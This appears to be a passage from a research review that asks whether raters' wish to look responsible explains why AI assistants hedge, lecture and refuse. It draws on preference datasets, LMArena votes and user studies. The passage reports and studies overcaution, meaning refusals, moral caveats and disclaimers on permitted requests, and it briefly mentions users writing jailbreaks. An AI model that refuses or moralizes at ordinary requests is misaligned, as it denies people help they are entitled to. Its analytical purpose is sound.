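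Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the experiments' results, and even paying participants to confirm the expectation did not consistently change them.

These results suggest that a hint about what someone wants has little effect on strangers in a single session, but they are weak evidence about experienced raters. Participants in these studies had little reason to care what the researchers hoped for. A rater who wants more work from the same client has more reason to care what that client likes, and may spend weeks learning it.

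### Judging, justifying and choosing for others

Experiments on moral condemnation are closer to rating, because participants judge someone else's behaviour. Jordan and Rand found that people express more outrage when they have no better way to show good character, even when they are anonymous, which suggests that even an imagined audience matters. Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien (2007) tested real audiences in *Audience Effects on Moralistic Punishment*, letting people pay to punish someone who had treated another player badly. Participants paid more when somebody would learn of their decision, even if only the experimenter would.

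People who condemn others may also gain from it. *Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) found that people place more trust in someone who has paid to punish selfishness. This finding applies less well to a rater who prefers a response that lectures the user, because the rater gives up no money and the user who asked about Acme has done nothing wrong. The comparison fits best when a request looks suspicious, since the rater can then show disapproval of the person who made it.

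Raters also answer to reviewers. Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) covers experiments in which people expect to justify their judgments. People tend to move towards the views of the person they will answer to when they know those views. They tend to think more carefully and self-critically when they don't know the views and learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves. Raters should therefore favor disclaimers more if they know their reviewer likes them, but might label more thoughtfully if they don't know the reviewer's tastes, so making raters more accountable would not necessarily make them more cautious.

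A rater who compares answers to a stranger's question is also choosing on someone else's behalf. In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) gave doctors a choice between two cancer treatments, one with a higher death rate but fewer lasting complications. When the doctors imagined being the patient, 37.8% chose the treatment with the higher death rate, but only 24.5% recommended it when advising a patient.

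This gap of 13 points is larger than most of the others here but harder to interpret. The doctors may have wanted to avoid blame for a death, or they may have given more weight to survival when the life was someone else's. The corresponding explanations for a rater are self-presentation and concern for a stranger. An experiment that changes only who receives the advice cannot separate them.

### Experiments on annotators

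Experiments on people who label text have mostly varied the instructions, the interface or the pay. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked annotators whether tweets were offensive. When the task highlighted that a tweet was in African American English, annotators were less likely to call it offensive. They may have understood the tweet better, or they may have worried about looking prejudiced. If the worry explains the result, self-presentation made them more lenient, whereas the claim that it causes moralizing in AI assistants assumes it makes raters stricter.

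Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a screen for labelling hate speech and offensive language. The share of tweets labelled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and models trained on the labels made different predictions. This is direct evidence that labelling conditions can affect a trained model. But every version had the same audience, so the experiment did not test the effect of self-presentation.

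Small changes to a form can have large effects in surveys too. Yan describes an experiment in which people reported their number of sexual partners in the past five years. The average answer was 2.6 when the options stopped at "5 and more" and 5.3 when they went up to "100 and more". Respondents may have inferred from the options what was normal. Raters could similarly infer which faults matter from a form with several boxes for safety problems and none for preachiness.

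Instructions meant to make an embarrassing answer acceptable are less reliable. Yan also lists experiments in which researchers prefaced a question with a remark, for example that almost everyone has committed vandalism at some time. Admissions of vandalism rose by 71% and 24% in the two vandalism experiments. Admissions of drink-driving rose by 63% in one experiment but fell by 10% and 28% in two others. Telling raters that it is fine to prefer a blunt answer might therefore have no effect, or might remind them that somebody could object.

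*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested social and financial incentives on online workers analysing the content of websites. Workers were more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would answer and had money at stake. Most of the other incentives had weak effects. The task had correct answers, so agreeing with peers generally meant being right. But when people compare two replies about Acme, the same incentive could reward them for guessing which reply others would consider respectable.

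No published experiment appears to have varied who could see raters' choices as they compared an assistant's answers. The consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose for rating data would not test whether being watched changes those choices.

### How much of this applies to raters

In the invented Acme example, raters who cared about looking responsible chose the lecture 57% of the time instead of 40%. This requires 17 of every 60 choices that would have gone to the plain answer, or about 28%, to switch to the lecture. Among Hanmer's nonvoters, 24.8% falsely said they had voted, but some of them probably misremembered, and nearly everyone knows that voting is the respectable answer. The invented shift of 17 points is therefore probably too large for ordinary requests.

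A shift of 6.5 points, like the average demand effect, would be a more cautious guess. If raters privately chose the lecture 40% of the time, the shift would raise that to 46.5%. With the same training settings as before (β = 0.1 and lectures in 10% of replies at the start), the assistant would end up lecturing in about 3% of replies instead of 0.2%, which is still less often than at the start. But if raters were privately indifferent between the two answers, the same shift would raise lectures from 10% of replies to about 60%. An effect of this size therefore matters most for requests where raters have little preference between a plain answer and a cautious one.

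The effect could be smaller or larger among raters than among survey respondents. A rater has no embarrassing conduct to hide, and preferring the plain answer about Acme reveals much less about her than admitting to cocaine use would, so she has less reason to change her answer. But a survey respondent who changes her answer has to lie, which many people dislike doing. A rater can pick the lecture without lying, because no record of her real preference exists and she can easily persuade herself that caution was better.

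The effect probably also varies with the subject. Questions about sensitive subjects like suicide, drugs or race have a more obviously respectable answer than questions about cooking or spreadsheets, so self-presentation more plausibly explains lectures on sensitive subjects than it explains disclaimers spread evenly over everything an assistant writes.

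## What paid raters and volunteers reward in recorded preference data

Developers and academics have published several large collections of preference labels, which show what kinds of answer people chose when they compared an assistant's replies. These collections can show whether raters favoured cautious answers, but not why. If raters marked cautious answers down, their labels would have made such answers rarer, however much some raters wanted to look responsible.

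In the published labels, paid raters tended to prefer refusals of violent or illegal requests, but on most other requests they marked down answers that hedged or deflected.

### Finding out what raters preferred

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method that first finds how answers differ, then checks which differences predict raters' choices. Researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do when they count disclaimers in chosen and rejected answers. The team applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

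The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then subtracts one answer's list from the other's to represent how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components, reduces these differences to 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any pair. One feature might be positive when answer A refuses and answer B complies, and negative when the reverse is true.

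The features have no names at this point, so Movva and colleagues give GPT-5 five pairs in which a feature is strong and have it describe how the two answers differ, for example "refuses user's request". A smaller model then applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the smaller model's judgments correlate reliably with the feature's values.

The last step relates each feature to the labels:

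P(A over B) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here *z* is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers fitted to the data. The formula includes length because raters often prefer longer answers and refusals are usually short. Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate. A change of −14 points could mean that, with length held constant, an answer wins 43% of the time when it shows more of the feature than its rival and 57% when it shows less.

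On average, the features achieve 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF, the dataset most relevant to the self-presentation claim, they achieve only 30%, so the list misses much of what those raters liked or disliked. The results are also correlations, and answers that hedge may be worse in other ways that the length term does not control for.

### Refusals, hedges and opinions

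HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of comparisons by paid raters, made for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. PRISM contains ratings from paid online workers in 35 countries, who talked to various models in late 2023, often about their own values or a controversial topic. On LMArena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The Reddit dataset contains comments written by people, with other users' votes as the labels.

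| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
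| PRISM | Asserts a definitive opinion | −8 | 23% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing, including disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

In the two HH-RLHF results, the same group of raters preferred refusals when the request was violent or illegal but disliked uncertainty and deflection elsewhere, which is evidence against any simple claim that raters reward hedging. The second pattern affected more than twice as many pairs. Under the ideal training conditions of the earlier worked example, a win rate of 43% against 57% corresponds to a reward model score about 0.28 points lower. With β = 0.1, an assistant that hedged or deflected in 10% of its replies before training would do so in fewer than 1% afterward.

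Self-presentation could still have influenced these labels. Raters may have disliked hedging even more than their choices showed. If so, their wish to look responsible only slowed its decline. Hedged answers may also have won on some subjects, such as medicine, even though they lost on average across the whole dataset.

The preference for refusing violent and illegal requests fits the self-presentation claim, but sincere caution, concern for a victim or obedience to guidelines would explain it equally well.

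PRISM's raters disliked both evasion and strong opinions. A neutral tone that avoided partisan language raised an answer's win rate by 9 points, but only if the answer dealt with the subject. A rater would choose such answers whether they wanted to look fair-minded or to learn about both sides of abortion.

Unqualified answers won more often on Reddit, but people wrote them, so that result is weak evidence about assistants. It does show that a preference for direct answers isn't limited to paid raters. Cautionary and corrective advice didn't affect a Reddit comment's chances of winning.

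### Lectures on harmless requests

Moralizing is distinct from uncertainty and refusal, and the best evidence on it comes from Community Alignment, a dataset in which a single model wrote four answers reflecting diverse values to each prompt. Some of these answers were in effect lectures. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The rater preferred an answer that recommended a classic tuxedo with a white shirt to one that began by saying sustainability should come first in fashion choices and suggested renting or buying second-hand.

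Movva and colleagues found the same pattern across the dataset. Emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, while giving practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique raised it by 36. Movva and colleagues conclude that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

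These results are strong evidence against the self-presentation claim, at least for harmless requests. Concern for the environment is a respectable opinion, so raters who wanted to look good could have favoured responses that emphasized sustainability, but most did not. Movva and colleagues also estimated how much each feature's effect varied between raters. If those differences follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, only about 4% of raters would favour the ethical or philosophical reframing, and about 10% would favour the emphasis on sustainability.

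Results on moral judgment in other datasets are weaker and inconsistent. In HH-RLHF, avoiding "emotions or moral judgments" lowered an answer's win rate by 5 points. This is the only result in the seven datasets that looks as if paid raters rewarded moralizing, but the feature combines morality with emotion, and raters may just have liked warmth. In PRISM, avoiding moral and political judgments and controversial topics raised the win rate by 8 points. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, strongly judgmental language about the user's behaviour or situation raised the win rate by only 2 points, which is probably too small to distinguish from chance.

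### Raters' dislike of uncertainty

Researchers had noticed that raters dislike hedging before Movva and colleagues measured it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why 2023 models sounded so confident. They gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, multiple-choice questions with various instructions, most of which asked the models to say how certain they were. The models expressed certainty in 20% of their answers and doubt in 14%, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The GPT-3 and Llama 2 versions from before RLHF expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions after RLHF expressed certainty more often.

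Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, for expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure" and of certainty such as "I'm certain". Doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Certainty was also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore liked plain statements best, marked down doubt and did not reward expressions of certainty.

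A public reward model trained on those datasets penalized hedging much more than the raters did. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. By the usual formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and doubtful openings means that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time, but their actual preference was slight. The comparison is rough because Zhou and colleagues tested only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", but it suggests that training can turn raters' mild dislike of hedging into a heavy penalty.

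Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told models to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively, and hid these instructions from the raters. The tasks were summarizing news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things. One group of raters scored the answers' quality, and another scored their assertiveness. The two scores had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious answers received the worst quality ratings.

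Raters also trusted assertive answers too much. Judged against the researchers' own careful checks, they missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The cautious answers contained fewer errors than ordinary answers, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but raters thought they contained more.

The instruction to be cautious also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers, which probably explains some of the poor ratings. In a separate experiment on ordinary answers, Hosking and colleagues found that an unnecessary refusal lowered an answer's quality score more than any other fault, including factual errors.

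These raters had a financial reason to be careful, because Hosking and colleagues accepted only workers with a 100% approval rating on earlier tasks, and they could have lost that rating if their work was rejected. If fear of rejection generally pushed raters towards guarded answers, these ratings might have shown some sign of it. But preferring a direct product description doesn't make a rater look irresponsible, so the result may not extend to questions about medicine or drugs.

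A wish to impress others could contribute to the dislike of hedging, because a rater who wants to look knowledgeable may prefer an answer that sounds knowledgeable. In the earlier notation, *s* would then be negative for epistemic hedges, even if it were positive for warnings and refusals.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in LMArena votes. In *Feedback Forensics*, they had an AI model mark which of two answers showed more of a given trait, then compared the marks with the votes. They scored each trait by multiplying the agreement between marks and votes, beyond chance, by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the answers. Voters favoured confident statements (+0.10) and disfavoured an avoidant tone (−0.07), admissions of limitations or uncertainty (−0.05) and refusals (−0.05).

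The figure for refusals is consistent with the 31 points that Movva and colleagues found, though it is much smaller. Refusals distinguished the answers in only 16% of the pairs they analysed, and 0.16 × −0.31 is about −0.05.

Reward models still have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Developers who want honest hedges therefore have to correct for this bias, and the paper describes a method that reduces it.

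Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what PRISM's 1,396 participants said they wanted from an AI with how they later rated 29,347 answers. They coded markers of caution as one category and refusals or mentions of being an AI as another. Participants who said safety mattered to them did not reward either category significantly more than others did.

On 100-point scales, the average stated importance of safety fell from 80.5 in the opening survey to 72.1 as a reason for choosing a particular answer. Factuality fell slightly further, from 88.7 to 79.4. If social desirability bias had inflated the survey ratings for safety, they should have fallen unusually far. Chen and colleagues also found that people who prioritized a quality favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it. Participants may have wanted safe answers without seeing a stock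 phrase of caution as a sign of safety.

### Separating disclaimers from hedges

The self-presentation claim is more plausible for protective disclaimers than for epistemic hedges, because "please consult a professional" makes an answer look responsible, while "I'm not sure this is right" makes it look weak. Few analyses of preference labels separate the two. The LMArena feature with a change of −21 points includes disclaimers, hypothetical wording and claims attributed to other people. The HH-RLHF feature combines uncertainty with deflection. Zhou and colleagues counted expressions of doubt but not referrals to professionals.

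The closest thing to a separate measurement of disclaimers comes from PRISM, where avoiding the phrase "As an AI" raised an answer's win rate by 5 points and not mentioning being an AI at all raised it by 8. Raters apparently disliked this kind of disclaimer, although it often introduces a refusal, which they also disliked. No published analysis appears to have measured how raters respond to the most common protective disclaimer, a referral or warning added to an otherwise complete answer.

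Studies of what models write show that even referrals and statements of incompetence need separate counts. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Of these answers, 85% included a recommendation to consult a professional, but only 11% included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The rate of such statements varied greatly between models. It was below 2% for 21 of them and 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

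Assistants still refer people to doctors, even though Sharma and colleagues reported a decline in medical disclaimers. Many of the referrals are probably appropriate. The models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers but 66% of answers to clinicians asking about the same cases, so the referrals partly depended on who was asking.

Hedges should be distinguished from disclaimers because a well-placed hedge changes what people do. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to an AI's contributions only where it was wrong. Acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones did not change significantly. When an automatic estimate of the AI's uncertainty determined where the hedges went, none of the differences was statistically significant. Raters who mark down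 every hedge therefore discourage something that can help users, provided the assistant can identify when it is likely to be wrong.

Noncommittal answers could also spread without raters' approval. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to be vaguer, with many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs. Reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges on more than half of the pairs, and generally favored vague answers more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape criticism in training data because they are hard to prove wrong. The questions were about language-processing research, so the result may not apply to evasive answers about investments or medicine.

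### Anonymous voters as a comparison

Comparing LMArena's voters with paid raters provides a rough natural experiment on the effect of having an audience. Paid raters work for a client, and often a reviewer checks their work. LMArena's voters are visitors who don't depend on the site for income, and nobody checks whether they voted responsibly. If people choose refusals to impress an audience, LMArena's voters should like refusals less than paid raters do.

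Refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points on LMArena, the largest effect of any feature there, and leaving out sexual or intimate descriptions lowered it by 14 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and that voters almost always chose the answer that complied. HH-RLHF's raters had the opposite preference on violent and illegal requests.

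But much else differs between the two groups. Many of the strongest LMArena examples were requests for explicit or disturbing fiction, which some people consider harmless, while the HH-RLHF feature concerned violence and crime. Anthropic's raters had instructions about what to prefer, while LMArena's voters apply their own standards. Paid raters have a reason to satisfy a client as well as to look good. LMArena's voters choose to visit the site, so they probably include many enthusiasts and people testing what a model will agree to write.

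Whether the person judging the answer also asked the question probably matters most. A visitor who asks for an explicit story usually wants one, and gets nothing from a refusal. A paid rater judging an answer to a request for help with a burglary has no use for the help, so they lose nothing by choosing the refusal. Concern for a stranger, obedience to guidelines and self-presentation would therefore all have more influence on the paid rater.

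The answers in HH-RLHF and LMArena also came from different models. The early models behind HH-RLHF refused in different ways and on different subjects from the newer models on LMArena, and labels can only show a preference about something that varies between the answers being compared. Raters may have judged older refusals better or worse only because of the answers shown beside them.

PRISM's raters resembled both paid raters and volunteers in some ways. They were paid, and the researchers linked their ratings to a survey about their backgrounds and views, but they wrote their own prompts, as LMArena's voters do. An informative answer of several sentences, rather than a refusal or brief acknowledgment, raised the win rate by 44 points. Being paid and having one's choices recorded is therefore not enough to make people prefer refusals. However, PRISM's conversations were mostly about opinions,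 so they do not show whether the same people would have preferred that an assistant refuse to help with a burglary.

The natural experiment is therefore weak evidence for self-presentation. Paid raters and volunteers differ in the direction the claim predicts, but the requests, the instructions and the voters' interest in getting an answer could explain the whole difference. If LMArena's voters cared how they looked to themselves, they did not care enough to choose refusals.

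Raters' labels about refusals clearly affect a reward model, whatever the raters' motives. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on LMArena votes, and it preferred the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a test where guessing would be right 25% of the time. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which voters had most clearly favoured compliance over a refusal, and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other abilities. A bias in a small, distinctive set of labels can therefore determine how a reward model treats refusals, even if the same raters show no such bias elsewhere.

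### Inconsistent raters

Some apparent preferences in these datasets may not be real. Ghafouri and colleagues found that individual PRISM participants sometimes gave identical answers very different scores. One gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

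In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, 18.6% of majority harm verdicts flip when the least consistent raters are removed. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the remaining group harsher. Part of this relationship may be a side effect of the scale, because someone who gives almost every prompt 95 has little room to contradict herself by 15 points, the threshold for inconsistency.

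Inconsistent ratings are not evidence of self-presentation, because they can come from a bored rater picking at random, and a rater who always picks the respectable answer will pass any consistency test.

Removing inconsistent raters could even strengthen the effect of self-presentation. If some of the consistent raters in PluriHarms were harsh because they wanted to look responsible, removing the others would give them more influence on the majority verdict. But they may equally have been harsh because they thought harder about the possible harm, and we can't tell which from the scores. The raters also scored users' prompts rather than an assistant's answers, so a harsh score does not mean that the rater would have preferred a lecture.

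Self-presentation could cause inconsistency if a rater felt watched only some of the time, for example after a message from a reviewer. Detecting that would require a record of when she received such messages, which Ghafouri and colleagues did not have.

### Disagreements about how to refuse

Raters also disagree with each other, partly because of refusals. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and on 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. Most came from things like length, format or an ambiguous request.

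In MultiPref, 5% of the disagreements were between an answer that complied and one that refused, while 20% were between two refusals. Raters disagreed more often about how an assistant should refuse than about whether it should. In one example, the question was why Latinos are privileged. One answer said it was important to recognize that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologized and said it was important to correct the question's assumption. Both answers contain some moral instruction, so a rater who wanted to look responsible had no obvious choice between them. In HelpSteer2, none of the disagreements in the sample were between two refusals, probably because its prompts rarely called for one.

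This disagreement limits what self-presentation can explain. A shared wish to look responsible has a large effect on labels only if raters agree about which answer looks responsible. They probably agree when the request is for help with violence, but they may disagree about whether a polite or a stern refusal looks more responsible. In that case, the wish would lead raters to choose different answers, and its effects on the labels would partly cancel out.

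Training can remove the signs of disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when raters were divided as when they agreed. A narrow majority for one style of refusal could therefore affect an assistant as much as a near-unanimous preference.

Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge compare the pairs of refusals in MultiPref on which human raters had disagreed, and it favoured refusals that moralized or referred the user to professional help. Refusals that criticized the user's request or values won 65% of the time and lost 25%, with the rest tied. Those that encouraged professional help won 77% and lost 12%, while those that clearly stated a complete inability to comply won 22% and lost 71%. Using the judge's verdicts as preference labels could therefore make an assistant's refusals more judgmental, even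 if no rater was trying to look responsible.

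## How users react to refusals and lectures when they are the ones asking

A paid rater usually judges answers to somebody else's question. If raters reward caution partly to look responsible, they might approve of a cautious answer when rating it but resent it when they had asked the question. Nobody appears to have tested the same people in both positions, but votes, conversation logs and one large survey experiment show how people react when they ask the questions themselves.

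### Votes against refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 single-request comparisons from LMArena, where visitors could also declare a tie. Pasch wanted to separate ethical refusals from refusals for lack of ability, such as when a model can't look up today's gold price.

A search for phrases like "I cannot" found about 6,700 pairs that might contain a refusal, and Pasch labelled 3,500 answers from them by hand. A refusal that mentioned any ethical reason counted as ethical, even if it also mentioned a technical limit. An answer that raised a concern but still attempted the task counted as a disclaimer. Pasch trained a small language model on these labels. It correctly classified 88% of the held-out answers, and Pasch then used it to classify the whole collection.

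| Type of answer | Answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer | Change in win rate, with controls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – | – |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% | −37.5 |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% | −21.4 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% | −7.3 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% | −9.8 |

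The controls in the last column are the models involved, the length of both answers and how closely each answer matched the request.

Voters punished ethical refusals much more than technical ones, and Pasch suggests that ethical refusals may come across as patronizing. The gap may also depend on what the other model offered. A model that can't know today's gold price sometimes deserves to win by refusing, because the other model may have invented a price. If the visitor asked for a rude joke, though, the model that wrote one probably gave them what they wanted. An ethical refusal also need not contain a lecture, and Pasch's example is a bare apology to someone who asked how to hack a computer.

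Pasch found that an increase of one standard deviation in length raised the win rate of ethical refusals by 9 points but made no significant difference to technical refusals. This is some evidence that resentment of lectures isn't the main reason users dislike ethical refusals, because longer refusals have more room for moralizing and so should have done worse. But they also have more room for reasons and alternatives, and Pasch did not measure these separately.

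People also dislike refusals that contain no moral judgment of them. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with invented answers (hallucinations) than with refusals. Adding an explanation to occasional refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but it was still low.

Ethical refusals won somewhat more often when OpenAI's automatic moderation tool flagged the visitor's request. About 70% of these refusals were replies to requests the tool did not flag, such as light-hearted jokes or cheating in a video game. Refusals won 7% of those comparisons, against 11% when the tool flagged the request and 15% when it flagged the request as illicit. Even visitors who had asked for something illicit sometimes voted for the model that refused, perhaps because some of them were testing the models.

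These votes date from before 2025 and come from the same site as the preference data that showed a 31-point penalty for refusals, so the two results are not independent. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) reports that AI judges rate ethical refusals more favorably than these voters did.

### Lectures attached to an answer

Most research on refusals doesn't cover assistants that lecture the user and then help anyway. Pasch's work on ethical disclaimers is the closest evidence. In one example, a user asks for a betting formula to recover losses, and the model says it does not encourage gambling, then supplies the formulas.

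Answers with moral caveats won only 27% of their comparisons against ordinary answers. With controls, they won about 7 points less often and lost about 11 points more often. Their overall win rate was 38%, slightly higher than that of ordinary answers, but only because they often competed against outright refusals. Users therefore disliked moral caveats, but much less than they disliked refusals. They disliked technical disclaimers about as much as moral caveats, so there is little sign that a moral caveat is especially offensive once the user has the answer.

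A mild dislike could still have a large effect on training. For an otherwise average answer, the changes in wins and losses lower the log-odds of winning an untied comparison by about 0.5. Under the ideal training conditions of the earlier worked example (β = 0.1), an assistant trained only on these votes would go from adding moral caveats to 10% of its answers to adding them to less than 0.1%. Votes like these therefore cannot explain why assistants learned to add such caveats.

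The 7-point estimate is less certain than the figures for refusals. Ethical disclaimers made up only 2.9% of the hand-labelled answers, or about 100 examples, so the classifier had little to learn from. The category also includes partial and hypothetical answers, which may have lost because they were less useful. A cleaner test would show users the same complete answer with and without the moral sentence.

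Pasch's categories also do not separate protective disclaimers from other kinds. The technical disclaimer category includes "I cannot predict the lineup for sure," which is an epistemic hedge, and would presumably also include a statement that the model is not a doctor. *Curbside Chatbots* found that models disclaimed medical qualifications in 21% of their answers to questions about medication, but whether patients mind is still unknown.

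### Whether users leave after a refusal

People might adjust their votes to look good, but that motive is less likely to affect whether they leave a conversation. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations to estimate how often a refusal makes people leave.

People who make risky requests may be more likely to leave whatever the model does, so comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading. Kireyev's solution relies on the randomness in how models choose their words, which can lead the same model to refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, the logs of one GPT-4 Turbo model contain ten copies of the same request for an episode of a Disney series in which a character hypnotizes her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once.

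If chance alone decides which users are refused, any later difference between them and the other users is an effect of the refusal. Kireyev measures whether the user sends another message after the model's first reply. Exact repeats are too rare for the whole estimate, so the main method uses every conversation with at least a slight moderation risk. It predicts from the request's content and risk score how likely the model was to refuse and how likely the user was to continue after an answer. It then compares what refused users did with what similar users would have done if the model had helped them.

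The method assumes that, apart from content and risk, nothing affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues. This could be false because some users write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. If the model detects a jailbreak that Kireyev's measure of content misses, the refused users may be unusually persistent, and the method would then underestimate how much refusals discourage users from continuing. Kireyev calculated that in six of the 13 best-measured cases, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result.

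Without the adjustment, users of Koala-13B, an open model from 2023, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation after a refusal. With the adjustment, the difference was 3 points and no longer statistically significant.

Each of the 13 cases pairs one model with one source of conversations. Seven showed a clear loss, ranging from 2.9 points for GPT-4o on risky requests to 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In the other six, the loss was indistinguishable from zero. Across three successive versions of GPT-4, the loss fell from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. The newest model in the group, GPT-4.1 mini from April 2025, showed almost no effect (−0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +0.3). Its users may have minded refusals less, but they were also a small group of about 1,000 people who came back repeatedly.

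Many users who continue the conversation after a refusal have not accepted it. Kireyev had an AI model classify what users wrote next after a refusal. It found that 58% of the messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried jailbreaks or other pressure. Only 6.5% of messages that followed an answer tried jailbreaks or other pressure. Refusals therefore probably dissatisfy more users than they drive away.

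The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo lost 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones. This matches Pasch's result on length and is again hard to reconcile with the idea that users mainly object to being lectured. However, this is only one model, and many users of these research sites are enthusiasts and testers.

### What people endorse and how they react

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked users how they react to refusals and what they believe an assistant should refuse, which votes and logs don't show. The 480 participants, all in the United States, each imagined putting eight questions to a chatbot. Every question came with a motive, such as finding classic jokes to fill a coffee-table book or finding jokes that could offend a particular group.

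The chatbot either answered fully or used one of four kinds of refusal. A direct refusal gave no reason, an explained refusal gave one, and a redirection offered related help instead. In partial compliance, a kind of evasive answer, the chatbot gave general information without usable details and never mentioned that it was refusing. Participants rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the average difference between each kind of refusal and a full answer.

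| Reply | Ethical appropriateness | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −2.36 | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.98 |
| Explained refusal | −1.45 | −2.68 | +2.31 | −2.19 |
| Redirection | −1.71 | −2.74 | +2.27 | −2.25 |
| Partial compliance | −0.62 | −1.41 | +1.11 | −1.21 |

Partial compliance did less than half as much damage as a direct refusal on every measure here. It may have done well because participants didn't notice the chatbot was withholding anything. If so, its popularity is a doubtful reason to train assistants to use it.

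Every kind of refusal lowered participants' satisfaction ratings more than their ratings of ethical appropriateness. With an explained refusal, satisfaction fell by almost twice as much. Because the same people gave both ratings to the same replies, this is the closest available evidence that people dislike refusals more than they disapprove of them. Participants still rated refusals as less ethical than a full answer.

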